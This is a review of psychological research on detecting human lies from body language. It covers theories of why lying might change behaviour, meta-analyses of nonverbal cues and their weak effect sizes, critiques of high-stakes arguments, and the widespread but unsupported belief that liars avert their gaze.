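# Lie detection from body language: the evidence on nonverbal cues and on automated tools

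## How lying might change behaviour, and how researchers test it

Lie detection from body language is the practice of judging whether people are lying from their face, eyes, posture, movement and voice. *Reading Lies*, by Vrij, Hartwig and Granhag, traces the idea to a claim from about 900 BC that liars shiver and fidget, and finds that it still appears in American interrogation manuals, training seminars and popular books. Courts also rely on it. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) cites model instructions that tell American jurors to weigh a witness's demeanour on the stand. *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior* (Vrij and Fisher, 2020) describes a programme at US airports, begun after the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which trained officers watched passengers for signs such as looking down or covering the mouth while speaking. Software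 developers have since tried to automate this kind of observation.

Detecting lies from body language requires three things. Lying must change the liar's behaviour in some regular way. A person or a program must then notice the change and distinguish it from fidgeting or hesitation that has other causes. Finally, the judgement must be reliable enough for the decision based on it, whether that is a follow-up question or an arrest. The second and third requirements depend on the first, and psychologists have offered several quite different reasons why lying should change behaviour.

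### Lies, cues and ground truth

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false but wants someone else to believe. A witness who misremembers the colour of a car is mistaken, not lying, so there is no reason to expect her face to show it. Lying usually involves both hiding and faking, which Ekman and Friesen distinguished in *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (1969), the article that began modern theorising on the subject. A nervous job applicant, for example, has to hide signs of nervousness and also fake confidence, because showing neither would look odd.

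Nonverbal cues come from the face, eyes, body or sound of the voice, rather than from the content of what someone says, such as the details of an alibi. They include pitch, pauses and "um". A cue to deception is a behaviour that occurs more or less often, on average, when people lie than when they tell the truth, so many liars may never show it and many honest people may.

Ground truth is independent knowledge of whether a statement was a lie. If a detective concludes from a suspect's squirming that he lied, and a researcher then classifies him as a liar on that basis, squirming will appear to be a strong cue to lying whether or not he lied.

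### The standard experiment

In laboratory studies, researchers know who is lying because they assign some volunteers to lie and others to tell the truth. Ideally they do this at random, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. The lie may concern an opinion, a mock theft or an invented errand. Vrij and Fisher describe two experiments in which participants took a ferry and some of them smuggled an object. In the second experiment, two confederates approached the participants and pretended to be looking for someone.

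The researchers record everybody, and coders count or rate particular behaviours on the recordings, such as hand movements, smiles or seconds of eye contact, preferably without knowing who lied. The researchers then compare the liars' average with the truth tellers'. In many studies, other participants watch the recordings and say which people are lying. Bond and DePaulo call the people on the recordings senders, their statements messages, and the people who judge them receivers. Researchers use the coding to test whether the behaviour contains any information about lying, and the receivers' verdicts to test whether people manage to use that information.

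An invented example gives the measures that the research uses. Suppose truth tellers move their hands 10 times a minute on average and liars 8 times. Suppose also that the standard deviation within each group, the usual measure of how far individuals spread around their average, is 4. The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by that spread:

d = (10 − 8) / 4 = 0.5

By a common convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A test based on this cue could classify anyone who moves fewer than 9 times a minute as a liar. If the movements in each group follow a bell curve, the test correctly classifies about 60 in every 100 liars and about 60 in every 100 truth tellers. Its sensitivity, the share of lies it classifies as lies, and its specificity, the share of truths it classifies as truths, are therefore both about 60%. With equal numbers of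 liars and truth tellers, the test is right about 60% of the time, compared with a chance level of 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. A stricter rule, fewer than 7 movements, would reduce false accusations from about 40 to about 23 in every 100 truth tellers, but it would identify only about 40 in every 100 liars.

So an effect that many psychologists would be pleased to publish is a poor test of whether a particular person is lying. Most of the nonverbal cues that researchers have measured are weaker than the invented cue in this example.

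Sensitivity and specificity need separate reporting because a single accuracy figure can hide a lopsided judge. Somebody who believes every statement has a specificity of 100%, a sensitivity of zero, and an accuracy of 50% when half the statements are lies. Real judges lean the same way, less extremely. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo pooled, receivers correctly classified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. This tendency to call statements true, whatever their actual status, is the truth bias. (Outside the laboratory liars are seldom half of the people under examination, and that changes what any of these figures is worth in practice.)

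### Real cases

An obvious objection to these experiments is that volunteers lie because a researcher told them to, so they have little to feel guilty about and don't risk prison if the lie fails. Knowable Magazine's *The truth about lying* quotes Joseph Buckley, president of John E. Reid and Associates, which trains American police in interrogation, as saying that the "guilty" participants "had nothing at stake".

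Recordings of real suspects meet that objection, but it is hard to establish who in them was lying. The Reid interrogation manual cites a field study of 60 suspects in support of its Behavior Analysis Interview, a list of 15 questions to which liars and truth tellers supposedly react differently. As Vrij and colleagues point out, and as the study's investigators acknowledged, nobody knew which of the 60 were lying. The study could therefore show that interviewers reached verdicts, and perhaps that they agreed with each other, but not that their verdicts were correct.

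Samantha Mann, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth in England, agreed with the police that stakes matter. According to Knowable Magazine, she and her colleague Aldert Vrij went through hours of police interviews with a convicted serial killer, looking for passages in which the truth was known. A larger study used interviews with people suspected of murder, rape and arson. Vrij and Fisher report that these suspects looked at their interviewers about as much when lying as when telling the truth and moved less when they lied, which is not what one would expect if liars behaved nervously.

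Studies of real suspects are valuable but hard to do well. Researchers can use only the cases or passages where other evidence established the truth, and these may not resemble the cases in which police most want help. Researchers also can't assign suspects to lie or tell the truth. A suspect may lie about the night of the murder and tell the truth about his job, and the change of topic could itself alter his behaviour. In laboratory studies, researchers know who lied but can't be sure the lies resemble serious ones, whereas in real cases the lies are serious but it is less certain who lied. A finding that appears in both kinds of study therefore deserves more trust than one that appears in only one, and the finding that liars move less is arguably an example.

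### Emotion, arousal and leakage

According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, lie detection assumes that a person who knowingly lies enters a different psychological state from someone telling the truth, and that this state affects what other people can see and hear. Theories differ on what the state is.

The oldest explanation is emotion. In Ekman's version, a liar may feel fear of getting caught, guilt about the lie, or "duping delight", the excitement of fooling somebody. Strong feeling causes arousal, a general activation of the body, which shows as restless hands, shifting feet or a strained voice. There is good evidence for one part of this sequence, that liars feel more nervous. The ferry smugglers later reported feeling considerably more nervous than the non-smugglers did (d = 0.73 in one experiment and 0.62 in the other), and Vrij and Fisher cite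 a review of ten studies in which liars typically reported more nervousness too.

Liars may not all feel this way. Vrij and colleagues argue that the theory doesn't properly define which emotions liars should feel, or when. Bond and DePaulo suspect that people imagine much of the supposed guilt, because they condemn other people's lies while excusing their own. In their view, the actual liar has a reason for the lie and a justification ready, and so may feel very little guilt.

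Emotion would not give away a liar who could hide it perfectly, so Ekman and Friesen needed to explain why hiding fails and, in particular, where on the body it fails. They distinguished deception clues, which show that something is wrong but not what, from leakage, which reveals the concealed feeling or information itself. When someone claims to be happy, picking at her nails is a deception clue, while clenching her fist leaks the anger she is hiding.

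Their argument about location starts from what they called sending capacity, meaning how quickly a part of the body can produce a signal, how many distinguishable signals it can produce, and how visible it is. The face is the fastest and most visible part. Most of its expressions last under a second, and it is hard to hide. Legs and feet are slow, produce few distinct signals, and are often hidden under a table. Because faces are so informative, other people watch them and comment on them. This feedback teaches people to monitor their own faces, and with practice they learn to produce a convincing smile on demand. Nobody comments on feet, so people don't learn to monitor their feet and don't bother to fake signals with them.

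Contrary to most people's intuition, Ekman and Friesen predicted that the face, the best source of information in ordinary conversation, would be among the most misleading during a lie, because the liar controls it best. Legs and feet, which normally convey the least, should be a good place to look for signs such as tense positions, restless shifting and small, abortive movements of flight. Hands fall in between. People can easily keep them still or hide them, but most people do not lie with them, so a smiling person may be digging a finger into his own cheek. Ekman and Friesen thought the face could still reveal a lie, chiefly through expressions too brief for most observers to notice (later writers call them microexpressions) and clumsy fakes, such as a smile that lasts too long. They considered overall posture too easy to control to reveal much.

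Their evidence was thin. They had films of 120 short interviews with 40 women in a psychiatric hospital, and searched the case notes for interviews in which a patient had probably been concealing something. They felt certain of only three, involving two patients. They showed each film without sound to observers who did not know that the woman was a patient. One group saw only the face and head, another saw only the body from the neck down, and all the observers ticked adjectives that fitted her.

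In one film, a patient was playing down how upset she still was. Half of the 18 people who saw only her head called her friendly, compared with 14% of the 28 who saw only her body. Just 6% of the head group called her restless, compared with 50% of the body group. But large majorities of both groups also called her anxious, which she was supposed to be hiding. Ekman and Friesen attributed this to the end of the film, where she stopped pretending and cried. The film of the other patient fitted their hypothesis better, with 70% of those who saw her head calling her cheerful, compared with 11% of those who saw her body.

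These results fit the theory but test little of it, as Ekman and Friesen themselves said. Nobody had checked whether the hand and foot movements in the theory produced the observers' impressions, or compared the body with the words, and it was still uncertain what the patients were really concealing. Bodies might also look tenser than faces in people who are hiding nothing. Ekman and Friesen end the article by admitting that if leakage comes from inattention to one's own feet, people should be able to stop it fairly easily once they know about it.

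### Mental effort and self-control

Cognitive accounts attribute changes in a liar's behaviour to cognitive load, the mental effort that a task demands. Vrij and colleagues give several reasons why lying in an interview might demand more of it than telling the truth. Liars have to invent a story with enough detail to sound like real experience, while avoiding any detail that the interviewer could disprove. Lying also takes deliberate work, whereas the truth tends to come to mind automatically. Liars are less likely to assume they will be believed, so they put more effort into seeming credible. On these accounts, this effort leaves liars with less attention for their bodies, so they gesture and fidget less.

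Lying is not always mentally harder than telling the truth. A polite lie about a haircut follows a familiar script, and Bond and DePaulo note that such lies can take less effort than a carefully truthful answer. A rehearsed alibi may be easier to deliver than an honest attempt to recall an ordinary day three months ago. Even the researchers who have done most to develop the cognitive load account think that lying may produce no clear cues by itself, and that interviewers have to ask questions in special ways to bring them out. Almost all the success they report with those methods comes from examining what people say.

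Liars who attempt to control their behaviour hold still and try to look calm. They do this because they share the common belief that liars fidget and look away, and because they tend to overestimate how visible their inner states are, a mistake psychologists call the illusion of transparency. Honest people make the same mistake, but they expect their innocence to show, so they monitor themselves less. Vrij and Fisher add that control is itself tiring, so it can raise cognitive load and reduce movement further. Liars can also control themselves too much. Ekman and Friesen had already noticed that a speaker who stops making his usual gestures may seem not to mean what he says.

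These accounts differ on how much a liar should move, which anyone can count from video. Arousal should increase movement, while cognitive load and attempts to control behaviour should reduce it. All of these processes could operate in the same person at once, and the net effect would depend on the person, the lie and the questions.

Researchers can use these theories to explain any result. They can attribute more movement to arousal, less movement to cognitive load or attempted control, and no difference to these effects cancelling out. Vrij and colleagues concede that the evidence does not separate the theories well, because several of them predict the same patterns. The problem is worse in practice, because an interrogator with all the theories in mind can treat both fidgeting and stillness as suspicious.

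Studies that measure people's inner state as well as their behaviour help somewhat, because they can show which step of a theory is wrong. In the interviews behind *Factors that facilitate or impair kinesic and vocalic nonverbal behaviors* (2020), deceivers reported more negative arousal, mental effort and control of their behaviour than truth tellers. They gestured and moved less, and used more fillers such as "um", increasingly so as the interview went on. In the ferry experiments, the smugglers also felt more nervous than the others, but observers thought they looked no more nervous in the first experiment and less nervous in the second (d = 0.60). The emotional account seems to be right about what many liars feel, but wrong that these feelings make them fidget, which is the assumption interrogation manuals depend on.

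### Lying as ordinary social behaviour

Bella DePaulo, an American psychologist, questioned whether lying produces a special state. Her self-presentational account builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to a stage, and holds that people manage the impression they make nearly all the time. In an interview, liars and truth tellers both want to be believed, so both will sit up, meet the interviewer's eye and try not to look shifty. But liars know that their claim to honesty is false. They may therefore seem a little less committed to their stories and a little more deliberate.

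This theory predicts few and faint cues, and the evidence so far fits that prediction fairly well. It also explains why words might reveal more than behaviour does. Vrij and colleagues observe that honest and lying suspects plan to behave in the same way but approach their stories differently. Honest suspects try to tell everything, while liars limit the details that someone could check. A sceptic could reply that a prediction of weak cues is easy to satisfy, since badly measured cues also look weak.

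Interpersonal deception theory, which the communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon proposed in 1996, focuses on the conversation rather than on the liar alone. The liar watches for doubt in the listener and adjusts, and the listener notices the adjustment and tries to hide the suspicion. Because this continues throughout the conversation, behaviour in the first minute may differ from behaviour in the tenth, and a liar facing a live questioner may act differently from one speaking to a camera. The idea that people react to each other does not predict which cue should appear when, and DePaulo and others objected that the theory was underdeveloped and generated no testable hypotheses.

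There is firmer evidence that an interviewer's behaviour can influence a suspect's. In one experiment that Vrij and colleagues review, a mock police officer fidgeted with his fingers in half of his interviews and kept them still in the other half. Both innocent and guilty suspects moved their fingers more when he fidgeted, and observers who later watched the recordings judged those suspects more deceptive. Interrogation manuals also sometimes advise officers to move closer to the suspect, but people tend to look away when someone moves into their personal space, and officers then read this as a sign of lying.

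### The frightened truth teller

The most serious problem with the emotional account is that honest people can be afraid too. An innocent suspect in a murder inquiry has good reason to fear being disbelieved, and the consequences may be the same as those a liar fears if caught, including more questioning, arrest and prison. No one has described how the body would show one fear differently from the other. Vrij and colleagues object that the theory confounds emotion with deception. Even a perfect detector of fear would be poor at detecting lies in any setting that frightens everybody.

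Truthful people may also think hard and control their behaviour. A witness may struggle to recall an ordinary evening, or choose every word carefully because a slip could look like guilt. An innocent person who has read that liars fidget may deliberately keep still.

High stakes may not make lies easier to detect, because they affect truth-tellers as well as liars. Ekman and Friesen confined their theory to lies that matter to the liar, and defenders of behavioural lie detection have long argued that cues will appear when the consequences are serious. But Bond and DePaulo expected that people who worry about being believed may look like the stereotypical liar even when they are telling the truth. A 2014 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond found that lies were no easier to detect from behaviour in settings likely to arouse strong emotion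 than in more trivial ones. The liars' motivation to succeed made no difference either. Few experiments involve stakes close to those of a murder charge, so these findings don't rule out that some lies are desperate enough to show, but they leave the claim about stakes unsupported.

Vrij and Fisher report that police officers who watched a selection of the interviews about murder, rape and arson thought the real suspects looked more nervous when telling the truth than when lying. The suspects were probably trying to look calm when they lied, but not when they told the truth.

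Some interviewers note how a suspect behaves during small talk at the start and treat any later change as a sign of deceit. This allows for the fact that some people are naturally fidgety. But truthful suspects may also behave differently when the conversation turns to the crime, because they are frightened.

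## How strongly nonverbal cues separate lies from truths

The theories disagree about whether a liar should move more, move less or look much the same, so only measurement can settle this. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) is the largest collection of measurements. It compiled 1,338 estimates from 116 studies of how 158 cues differed between lies and truths. By a later count, 102 of those cues were nonverbal.

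### The 2003 meta-analysis

DePaulo and her colleagues expressed each estimate as an effect size d, positive if the behaviour was more common in lies and negative if it was less common. They averaged the estimates for each cue across studies, giving larger samples more weight. Many researchers had reported a difference only as "not significant", and the team entered these results as zero. This is a cautious choice, but it pulls the averages towards zero, because a non-significant difference is rarely exactly zero.

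The team found that liars were somewhat less forthcoming than truth tellers, told less compelling stories, made a more negative impression and seemed more tense. Their stories also had fewer of the ordinary imperfections of honest ones, such as admitting they had forgotten something. Much of this concerns what people say. Many behaviours had little or no visible link to lying. Among the 88 cues with at least three estimates, the median effect size, ignoring its sign, was 0.10.

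The table gives results for the main nonverbal cues other than gaze. The last column is the highest accuracy a test could achieve using only that cue, when half the statements are lies.

| Cue | d | Number of studies | Accuracy of a test using only this cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil dilation | 0.39 | 4 | 58% |
| Looking or sounding nervous or tense | 0.27 | 16 | 55% |
| Tension in the voice | 0.26 | 10 | 55% |
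| Raised chin | 0.25 | 4 | 55% |
| Higher vocal pitch | 0.21 | 12 | 54% |
| Fidgeting of any kind | 0.16 | 14 | 53% |
| Gestures that illustrate speech | −0.14 | 16 | 53% |
| Pleasant facial expression | −0.12 | 13 | 52% |
| Foot or leg movements | −0.09 | 28 | 52% |
| Blinking | 0.07 | 17 | 51% |
| Shifts of posture | 0.05 | 29 | 51% |
| Relaxed posture | −0.02 | 13 | 50% |
| Smiling | 0.00 | 27 | 50% |
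| Hand movements | 0.00 | 29 | 50% |

Pupil dilation shows the largest effect, but only four studies measured it, and pupils also widen in dim light and during mental effort. The estimate for a raised chin comes from four studies too. The behaviours researchers have measured most often (hand movements, shifts of posture, leg movements and smiling) all have effects close to zero. This pattern is a reason to be wary of large effects found in a few studies, and the simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* suggest that many published estimates are greatly inflated.

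Tension, at 0.27, is the best supported of the stronger cues. Observers rated how nervous each person seemed overall, without counting specific behaviors, and found liars slightly more nervous. Counts of particular movements don't explain this difference. Fidgeting reaches 0.16 only in studies that combined all its forms. In studies that counted them separately, the difference was −0.01 for touching or scratching oneself and −0.12 for playing with objects, which liars did slightly less. The voice is a more plausible source of the impression, since both pitch and vocal tension were a little higher in lies.

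One partly nonverbal cue, "immediacy", separated lies from truths more strongly than any cue in the table. Liars seemed less direct and personally engaged in their words and voice (d = −0.55 across seven studies). This too is an impression, and it combines what people said with how they said it, so it is poor evidence for detecting lies from body language.

Vrij and colleagues narrowed the collection to the 50 cues that at least six studies had examined. Of these, 35 were at least partly nonverbal, and 25 of the 35 showed no relationship with deception. The other 10 had an average effect size of about 0.26. Matsumoto and Wilson (2023) defend nonverbal cues in *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*. They accept these figures but dispute what follows from them.

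A second meta-analysis, Siegfried Sporer and Barbara Schwandt's *Moderators of Nonverbal Indicators of Deception* (2007), covered 11 directly visible behaviours of the head and body. Only three were reliably associated with lying: nodding, hand movements, and foot and leg movements. Liars did less of all three, which supports the idea that they hold still. But DePaulo and colleagues found no difference in hand movements across 29 studies, and only a small reduction in illustrative gestures. The two teams drew on much the same literature, so their disagreement about one of the most studied cues suggests that the result depends on which studies a reviewer includes and what counts as a hand movement.

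Sporer and Schwandt were mainly interested in moderators, the circumstances that make an effect larger, smaller or reversed. For most behaviours, the results varied between studies by more than chance would explain. They depended on what the lie was about, whether the liar had time to prepare, how motivated the liar was, whether the experimenter had authorised the lie, how the experiment was designed, and how the researchers defined the behaviour. Sporer and Schwandt thought existing theories could not readily explain this variation, and warned practitioners against using these behaviours to judge whether someone is telling the truth.

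An average near zero can therefore hide real effects in opposite directions. Perhaps unprepared liars move less and prepared ones move more. An interviewer would need to know beforehand which kind of liar they were facing to use such a cue.

### From effect size to accuracy

The accuracy figures in the table come from the same reasoning as the invented example of hand movements, with the cut-off halfway between the two averages. That is the best single cut-off if both groups follow bell curves with the same spread and half the statements are lies. The averages are d standard deviations apart, so the cut-off is d/2 standard deviations from each. The share of each group on the correct side of it is

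accuracy = Φ(|d| / 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. The vertical bars mean that the sign is ignored, since a behaviour that liars show less often is as useful as one that they show more often.

For the median cue, with a d of 0.10, the formula gives an accuracy of Φ(0.05), or about 52%. Accuracy is 55% for tension and 58% for pupil dilation. Accuracy of 90% would require a d of about 2.56, which is larger than the d for the height difference between men and women.

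If an interviewer judged 100 liars and 100 truth tellers, and called everyone above the cut-off for tension a liar, they would catch about 55 of the liars and wrongly accuse about 45 of the truth tellers. Tossing a coin would, on average, give 50 of each. If the interviewer instead had to pick out the liar from a random pair of one liar and one truth teller, choosing the tenser person would be right about 58% of the time.

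Most of the assumptions in this calculation favor the interviewer. It assumes that the interviewer knows the best cut-off, which requires knowing how tense liars and truth tellers are on average in that setting, and applies it without error. But the calculation may underestimate the accuracy an interviewer could achieve if liars vary more than truth tellers, with some unusually still and others unusually restless. A rule that treats both extremes as suspicious could then do better than any single cut-off. Averages alone would not reveal this pattern.

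A d of 0.27 can still be a real difference, and a researcher with a few hundred people in each group would probably detect it.

### What combining cues can add

Several weak cues might add up to a strong signal if an observer weighs pitch, tension, gestures and facial expression together.

If the cues are unrelated to each other within each group, the best combination has an effect size equal to the square root of the sum of their squared effect sizes:

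combined d = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²)

Four unrelated cues with a d of 0.25 each would give a combined d of 0.50, raising accuracy from 55% with one cue to 60%. The gains slow down quickly. With a d of 0.26 per cue, the average that Vrij and colleagues calculated for the nonverbal cues that worked, it would take about 97 unrelated cues to reach 90% accuracy.

Real cues overlap, so each adds less information than it would alone. A tense voice is often higher-pitched, for example, so someone who has noticed the tension learns less from the pitch. Two cues with a d of 0.26 each have a combined d of only 0.30 if their correlation is 0.5, compared with 0.37 if they are unrelated. But overlap can also strengthen the case for body language, because a behaviour that is useless alone can help an observer correct another cue for something irrelevant, such as how restless a person generally is.

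*Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) examined how well combinations of cues work in practice. Hartwig and Bond looked for every study that had predicted deception statistically from two or more cues, and found 144 separate samples containing 26,866 messages. Researchers in each study had fitted an equation that weighted the cues to best separate known lies from known truths. Hartwig and Bond recorded the multiple correlation R, which measures how closely the equation's predictions match which messages were lies and which were truths, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. They excluded studies that had let a statistical procedure pick the cues, because that exaggerates success.

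The average R was 0.52, and Hartwig and Bond estimated that such equations would classify 67.86% of new statements correctly. This figure, usually rounded to 68%, is well above any in the table of single cues, and defenders of behavioural lie detection often cite it. Matsumoto and Wilson describe it as the result of a meta-analysis of clusters of nonverbal behaviour.

Most of the cues were verbal. In the average sample, 48% concerned the content of speech and another 14% came from written statements. Only 20% were visible behaviours and 11% were vocal, and the other 7% or so were general impressions such as nervousness. The 68% is therefore mainly a finding about words. Hartwig and Bond found that the mix of cues made no significant difference to R, but this is weak evidence that nonverbal cues are as informative as verbal ones, because the studies they compared differed in many other ways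 and R has a flaw that could easily hide a difference.

An equation looks more accurate than it is when it is tested on the same people it was fitted to. Suppose researchers measure 10 or 11 behaviours in 64 people, which is about the average for these samples, and none of the behaviours is related to lying. The best-fitting equation will still produce an R of about 0.4, because some behaviours will happen to be more common among the liars in that group. The equation will do no better than chance on new people, because those coincidences won't carry over to them.

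Hartwig and Bond acknowledged that the analyses "capitalize on chance". The proper remedy is to fit the equation to one set of people and test it on another. They did not have the data to do that for 144 samples, so they used a standard formula that estimates how far R should shrink on new cases, given the number of people and cues. It reduced the correlation from 0.52 to 0.42. They then converted 0.42 into a d of 0.93 and got the 68% from the same Φ(d/2) rule as above, without classifying any new statements.

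The size of the correction is also open to question. Hartwig and Bond define the sample size in the formula as the number of people, and in their typical study each person gave a single message. With their averages of 64 people and 10.6 cues, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.24 and an accuracy of about 60%. Leaving out one unusual study, which used 255 features of speech, raises the accuracy to about 63%. Using the average number of messages (about 187) instead of the number of people gives a correlation of 0.44, much closer to the published one. Averages are crude inputs because the studies varied enormously in size, but 68% looks optimistic.

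Another of Hartwig and Bond's results casts doubt on how much combining the cues helped. In the 114 samples where they could find the figures, the strongest single cue had an average correlation of 0.43 with deception, not far below the 0.52 for all the cues together. A correlation of 0.43 corresponds to 68% accuracy from one cue, whereas the best cue in the table reaches 58%. The two results are compatible because Hartwig and Bond took whichever cue did best in each sample. It could be pitch in one study and the number of details in the next, and part of its success would be luck. DePaulo and colleagues followed the same cue from study to study, which is closer to what an interviewer does when deciding in advance what to look for.

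The same distinction matters for Hartwig and Bond's claim that lie detection is "stable across settings". They compared how much R varied between samples with how much effects varied in 355 other areas of social psychology, and R was steadier than the effects in 300 of them. But each study had its own equation. A steady R means that researchers who already know which statements were lies can usually find some combination of cues that fits, but that combination may differ from study to study.

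Hartwig and Bond concluded that signs of deception appear "in constellations rather than single cues". But studies with more cues did no better than studies with fewer, though one might expect them to if that were the main explanation. Hartwig and Bond also point out that this statistical method works only where many people have told lies and truths in similar circumstances and somebody knows which were which. An officer questioning one suspect about a burglary has no such data.

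### The argument about stakes

David Matsumoto and Matthew Wilson make a serious argument, at length, that the signal is stronger than these averages suggest. Matsumoto is a psychologist at San Francisco State University and the founder of Humintell, a company that sells training in reading facial expressions and other behaviour. Wilson also gives Humintell as his affiliation. Their commercial interest in the answer is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

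Matsumoto and Wilson, like the interrogation trainer Joseph Buckley, object that the liars in most experiments had little at stake, and they apply this objection to the studies in the 2003 meta-analysis. Some participants sat alone and tried to hide a feeling or the pain of an unpleasant stimulus. Matsumoto and Wilson say that few if any participants had to lie about a crime or a malicious plan to somebody who would judge them and act on that judgement. They therefore think the meta-analysis shows only that few single behaviours give away low-stakes lies or suppressed feelings.

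Their main numerical evidence comes from the meta-analysis itself, through a 2012 article by the deception researchers Mark Frank and Elena Svetieva. When DePaulo and colleagues separated the studies by motivation, the effects were 0.35 for nervousness and 0.59 for vocal pitch among people with a special motive to succeed, while neither effect differed reliably from zero among people without one. Frank and Svetieva concluded that effects grow as the stakes in experiments come closer to those of a criminal case.

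DePaulo and colleagues agree that motivation mattered. They found that cues were more pronounced when people wanted to succeed, and stronger still when the lie concerned a transgression. In a 1983 experiment by DePaulo and two colleagues, observers who could see or hear the speakers' nonverbal behaviour caught the lies of motivated speakers more easily than those of unmotivated ones. When observers had only the words, the motivated speakers' lies were harder to catch. An average over all the studies, most of them with unmotivated participants, could therefore understate how strong the cues are when people care about being believed.

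Frank and Svetieva compare the high-motivation figure for pitch, 0.59, with an overall figure of 0.26, but the 0.26 is for vocal tension. The overall figure for pitch was 0.21. Even if the defenders are right about the figures for pitch and nervousness, an interviewer who relied on pitch alone (d = 0.59) would be right only 62% of the time, and one who relied on nervousness alone (d = 0.35) only 57%.

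The kind of motivation matters too. DePaulo and colleagues found the clearest cues when success mattered to people's identity, for example because they believed that good liars do well in their careers. Money and other material rewards had less effect. This fits the idea that people who try too hard to make an impression become stiff and unconvincing. It is weaker support for the idea that fear of punishment shows in behavior, which interrogators depend on. Applying the trend to suspects who face prison also assumes that it continues far beyond the incentives most researchers have tested, and that higher stakes don't change truth tellers' behavior as well.

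Hartwig and Bond found that neither motivation nor strong emotion made lies easier to detect. Their evidence included 16 samples in which the liars were highly motivated, mostly because they were covering up a crime. All of these lies arose in real life, typically in a criminal investigation. The R was 0.55 for these samples, 0.48 for those with moderate motivation and 0.54 for those with none, and the differences were not significant. Samples with strong emotion had an R of 0.55, and the others had an R of 0.51. Lies told in interviews were also no easier to detect than those told in monologues.

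Matsumoto and Wilson respond in a footnote that Hartwig and Bond studied combinations of cues, while the 2003 meta-analysis dealt with single ones. That is true, but Matsumoto and Wilson also hold that combinations are the right thing to study, and they cite Hartwig and Bond's 68% as evidence that combinations work. The same analysis therefore counts against their claim that higher stakes make lies easier to detect. They could reasonably reply that 16 samples are few, that nearly two-thirds of the cues were verbal, and that an inflated R could conceal a modest effect of stakes, but each of these points also weakens the 68% as evidence for combinations.

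Matsumoto and Wilson also cite stronger individual results. In a 1993 study by Klaus Fiedler and Isabella Walka, seven nonverbal channels gave an R of 0.83, which would correspond to an accuracy of about 93%. Randall Koper and Jerry Sahlman found a comparable correlation of 0.76 in a 1991 study. Both studies are in Hartwig and Bond's collection, where a quarter of the samples had an R of 0.70 or more and another quarter had 0.37 or less. Both results fall in the top quarter, so they give a misleading idea of the typical result. Matsumoto and Wilson acknowledge that adding more behaviours always improves the fit, that small samples make this problem worse, and that equations tuned to one set of data may not work on another.

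They also address the problem that truth tellers can be frightened too. In two of Matsumoto's mock-crime experiments, both liars and truth tellers reported stronger emotions than usual, though the two groups differed in only one of the experiments. Matsumoto and Wilson reason that if both groups are equally stressed, stress cannot explain any difference in their behaviour. This is correct as a point about experiments, but it undercuts the argument about stakes, which depends on liars feeling stronger emotions than truth tellers.

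Matsumoto and Wilson suggest comparing how the same person behaves when lying and when telling the truth. This controls for differences between calm and nervous people. It works only if both sets of questions would be equally threatening to someone answering honestly, so small talk can't be compared with questions about a crime.

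## Gaze aversion and the limits of a single cue

The most common belief about liars is that they look away. In the first survey reported in *A World of Lies* (2006), the Global Deception Research Team asked 20 men and 20 women in each of 58 countries, "How can you tell when people are lying?" Two coders, who did not know which country the written answers came from, sorted them into 103 beliefs. About 64% of the 2,320 participants mentioned that liars avoid eye contact. The next most common belief, that liars are nervous, came from 28%.

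Avoiding eye contact was the most common answer in 51 of the 58 countries. It was least common in the United Arab Emirates, where 20% mentioned it. But people don't write down everything they believe, so the team also gave a questionnaire to 40 people in each of 63 countries, asking whether liars make more eye contact than usual, less, or neither. Overall, 71.5% chose "less", as did 65% in the Emirates. Most participants in both surveys were students, but participants aged 30 or over gave similar answers.

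Professionals share the belief that liars avert their gaze. Vrij and Fisher cite a study in which 73% of 99 British police officers named gaze aversion as a cue they used, and *Strong, but Wrong* cites another that found the same belief among police officers, prosecutors and judges.

DePaulo and colleagues found almost no link between lying and either eye contact or gaze aversion. The effect size for eye contact was 0.01 across 32 studies, more studies than for any cue in the table above. For gaze aversion, which only six studies measured, it was 0.03. Taken literally, these figures mean that liars make very slightly more eye contact than truth tellers and also look away very slightly more. An interviewer who used either cue would do no better than chance. Sporer and Schwandt found no reliable association either, nor did the researchers who studied police interviews with real suspects.

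One exception is *Nonverbal cues to deception*, a 2024 mock-crime study in China, which reports that time spent looking away may be a sign of lying. One positive result among dozens of studies would not be surprising even if the true effect were zero. However, most research on cues comes from English-speaking Western countries, so it is hard to rule out that the relationship between gaze and lying is different elsewhere.

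Many people believe that liars avoid eye contact, though this is at best barely true. The Global Deception Research Team suggest that the belief is a moral lesson, because adults want children to feel ashamed of lying and to expect to get caught. People around the world associate shame with lowered eyes, so adults portray liars as unable to look at anyone. The team admit that this explanation is speculative. Experience does little to correct the belief, because people seldom find out that they have misjudged someone. Truthful people who sense suspicion become uncomfortable, which seems to confirm it. People also tend to think that liars made less eye contact than they really did.

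People may also rely on gaze less than they say. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond pooled studies of what leads observers to judge someone a liar. The correlation between eye contact and those judgements was only −0.15, compared with 0.59 for an impression of incompetence. Observers may judge from a general impression and then mention the eyes when asked for a reason.

### Why the cue carries over poorly

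Suppose that lying really does reduce eye contact a little. In an invented example, honest people look at an interviewer's face for 60% of the time on average. This habit varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and lying lowers everybody's figure by 1.5 points. The effect size is then

d = 1.5 / 15 = 0.10

This effect is already several times larger than the estimates for gaze. The best cut-off is eye contact for 59.25% of the time, and it gives the right answer in about 52% of cases. A shy woman who normally looks at people 40% of the time falls below the cut-off whether or not she is lying. A salesman who normally makes eye contact 75% of the time drops to 73.5% when he lies, still well above the cut-off. The cut-off separates people by how much eye contact they normally make, and lying hardly affects which side they fall on.

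Part of this variation comes from upbringing. Some communities consider it rude to look an elder or an official in the eye, while others consider it rude not to. If average eye contact in two communities differed by 15 points, the difference would be ten times the effect of lying in the example. An interviewer used to the community with more eye contact would mistake many truthful people from the other for liars. People in nearly all the countries surveyed believe that liars look away, but an interviewer and a suspect may still disagree about how much looking away is normal.

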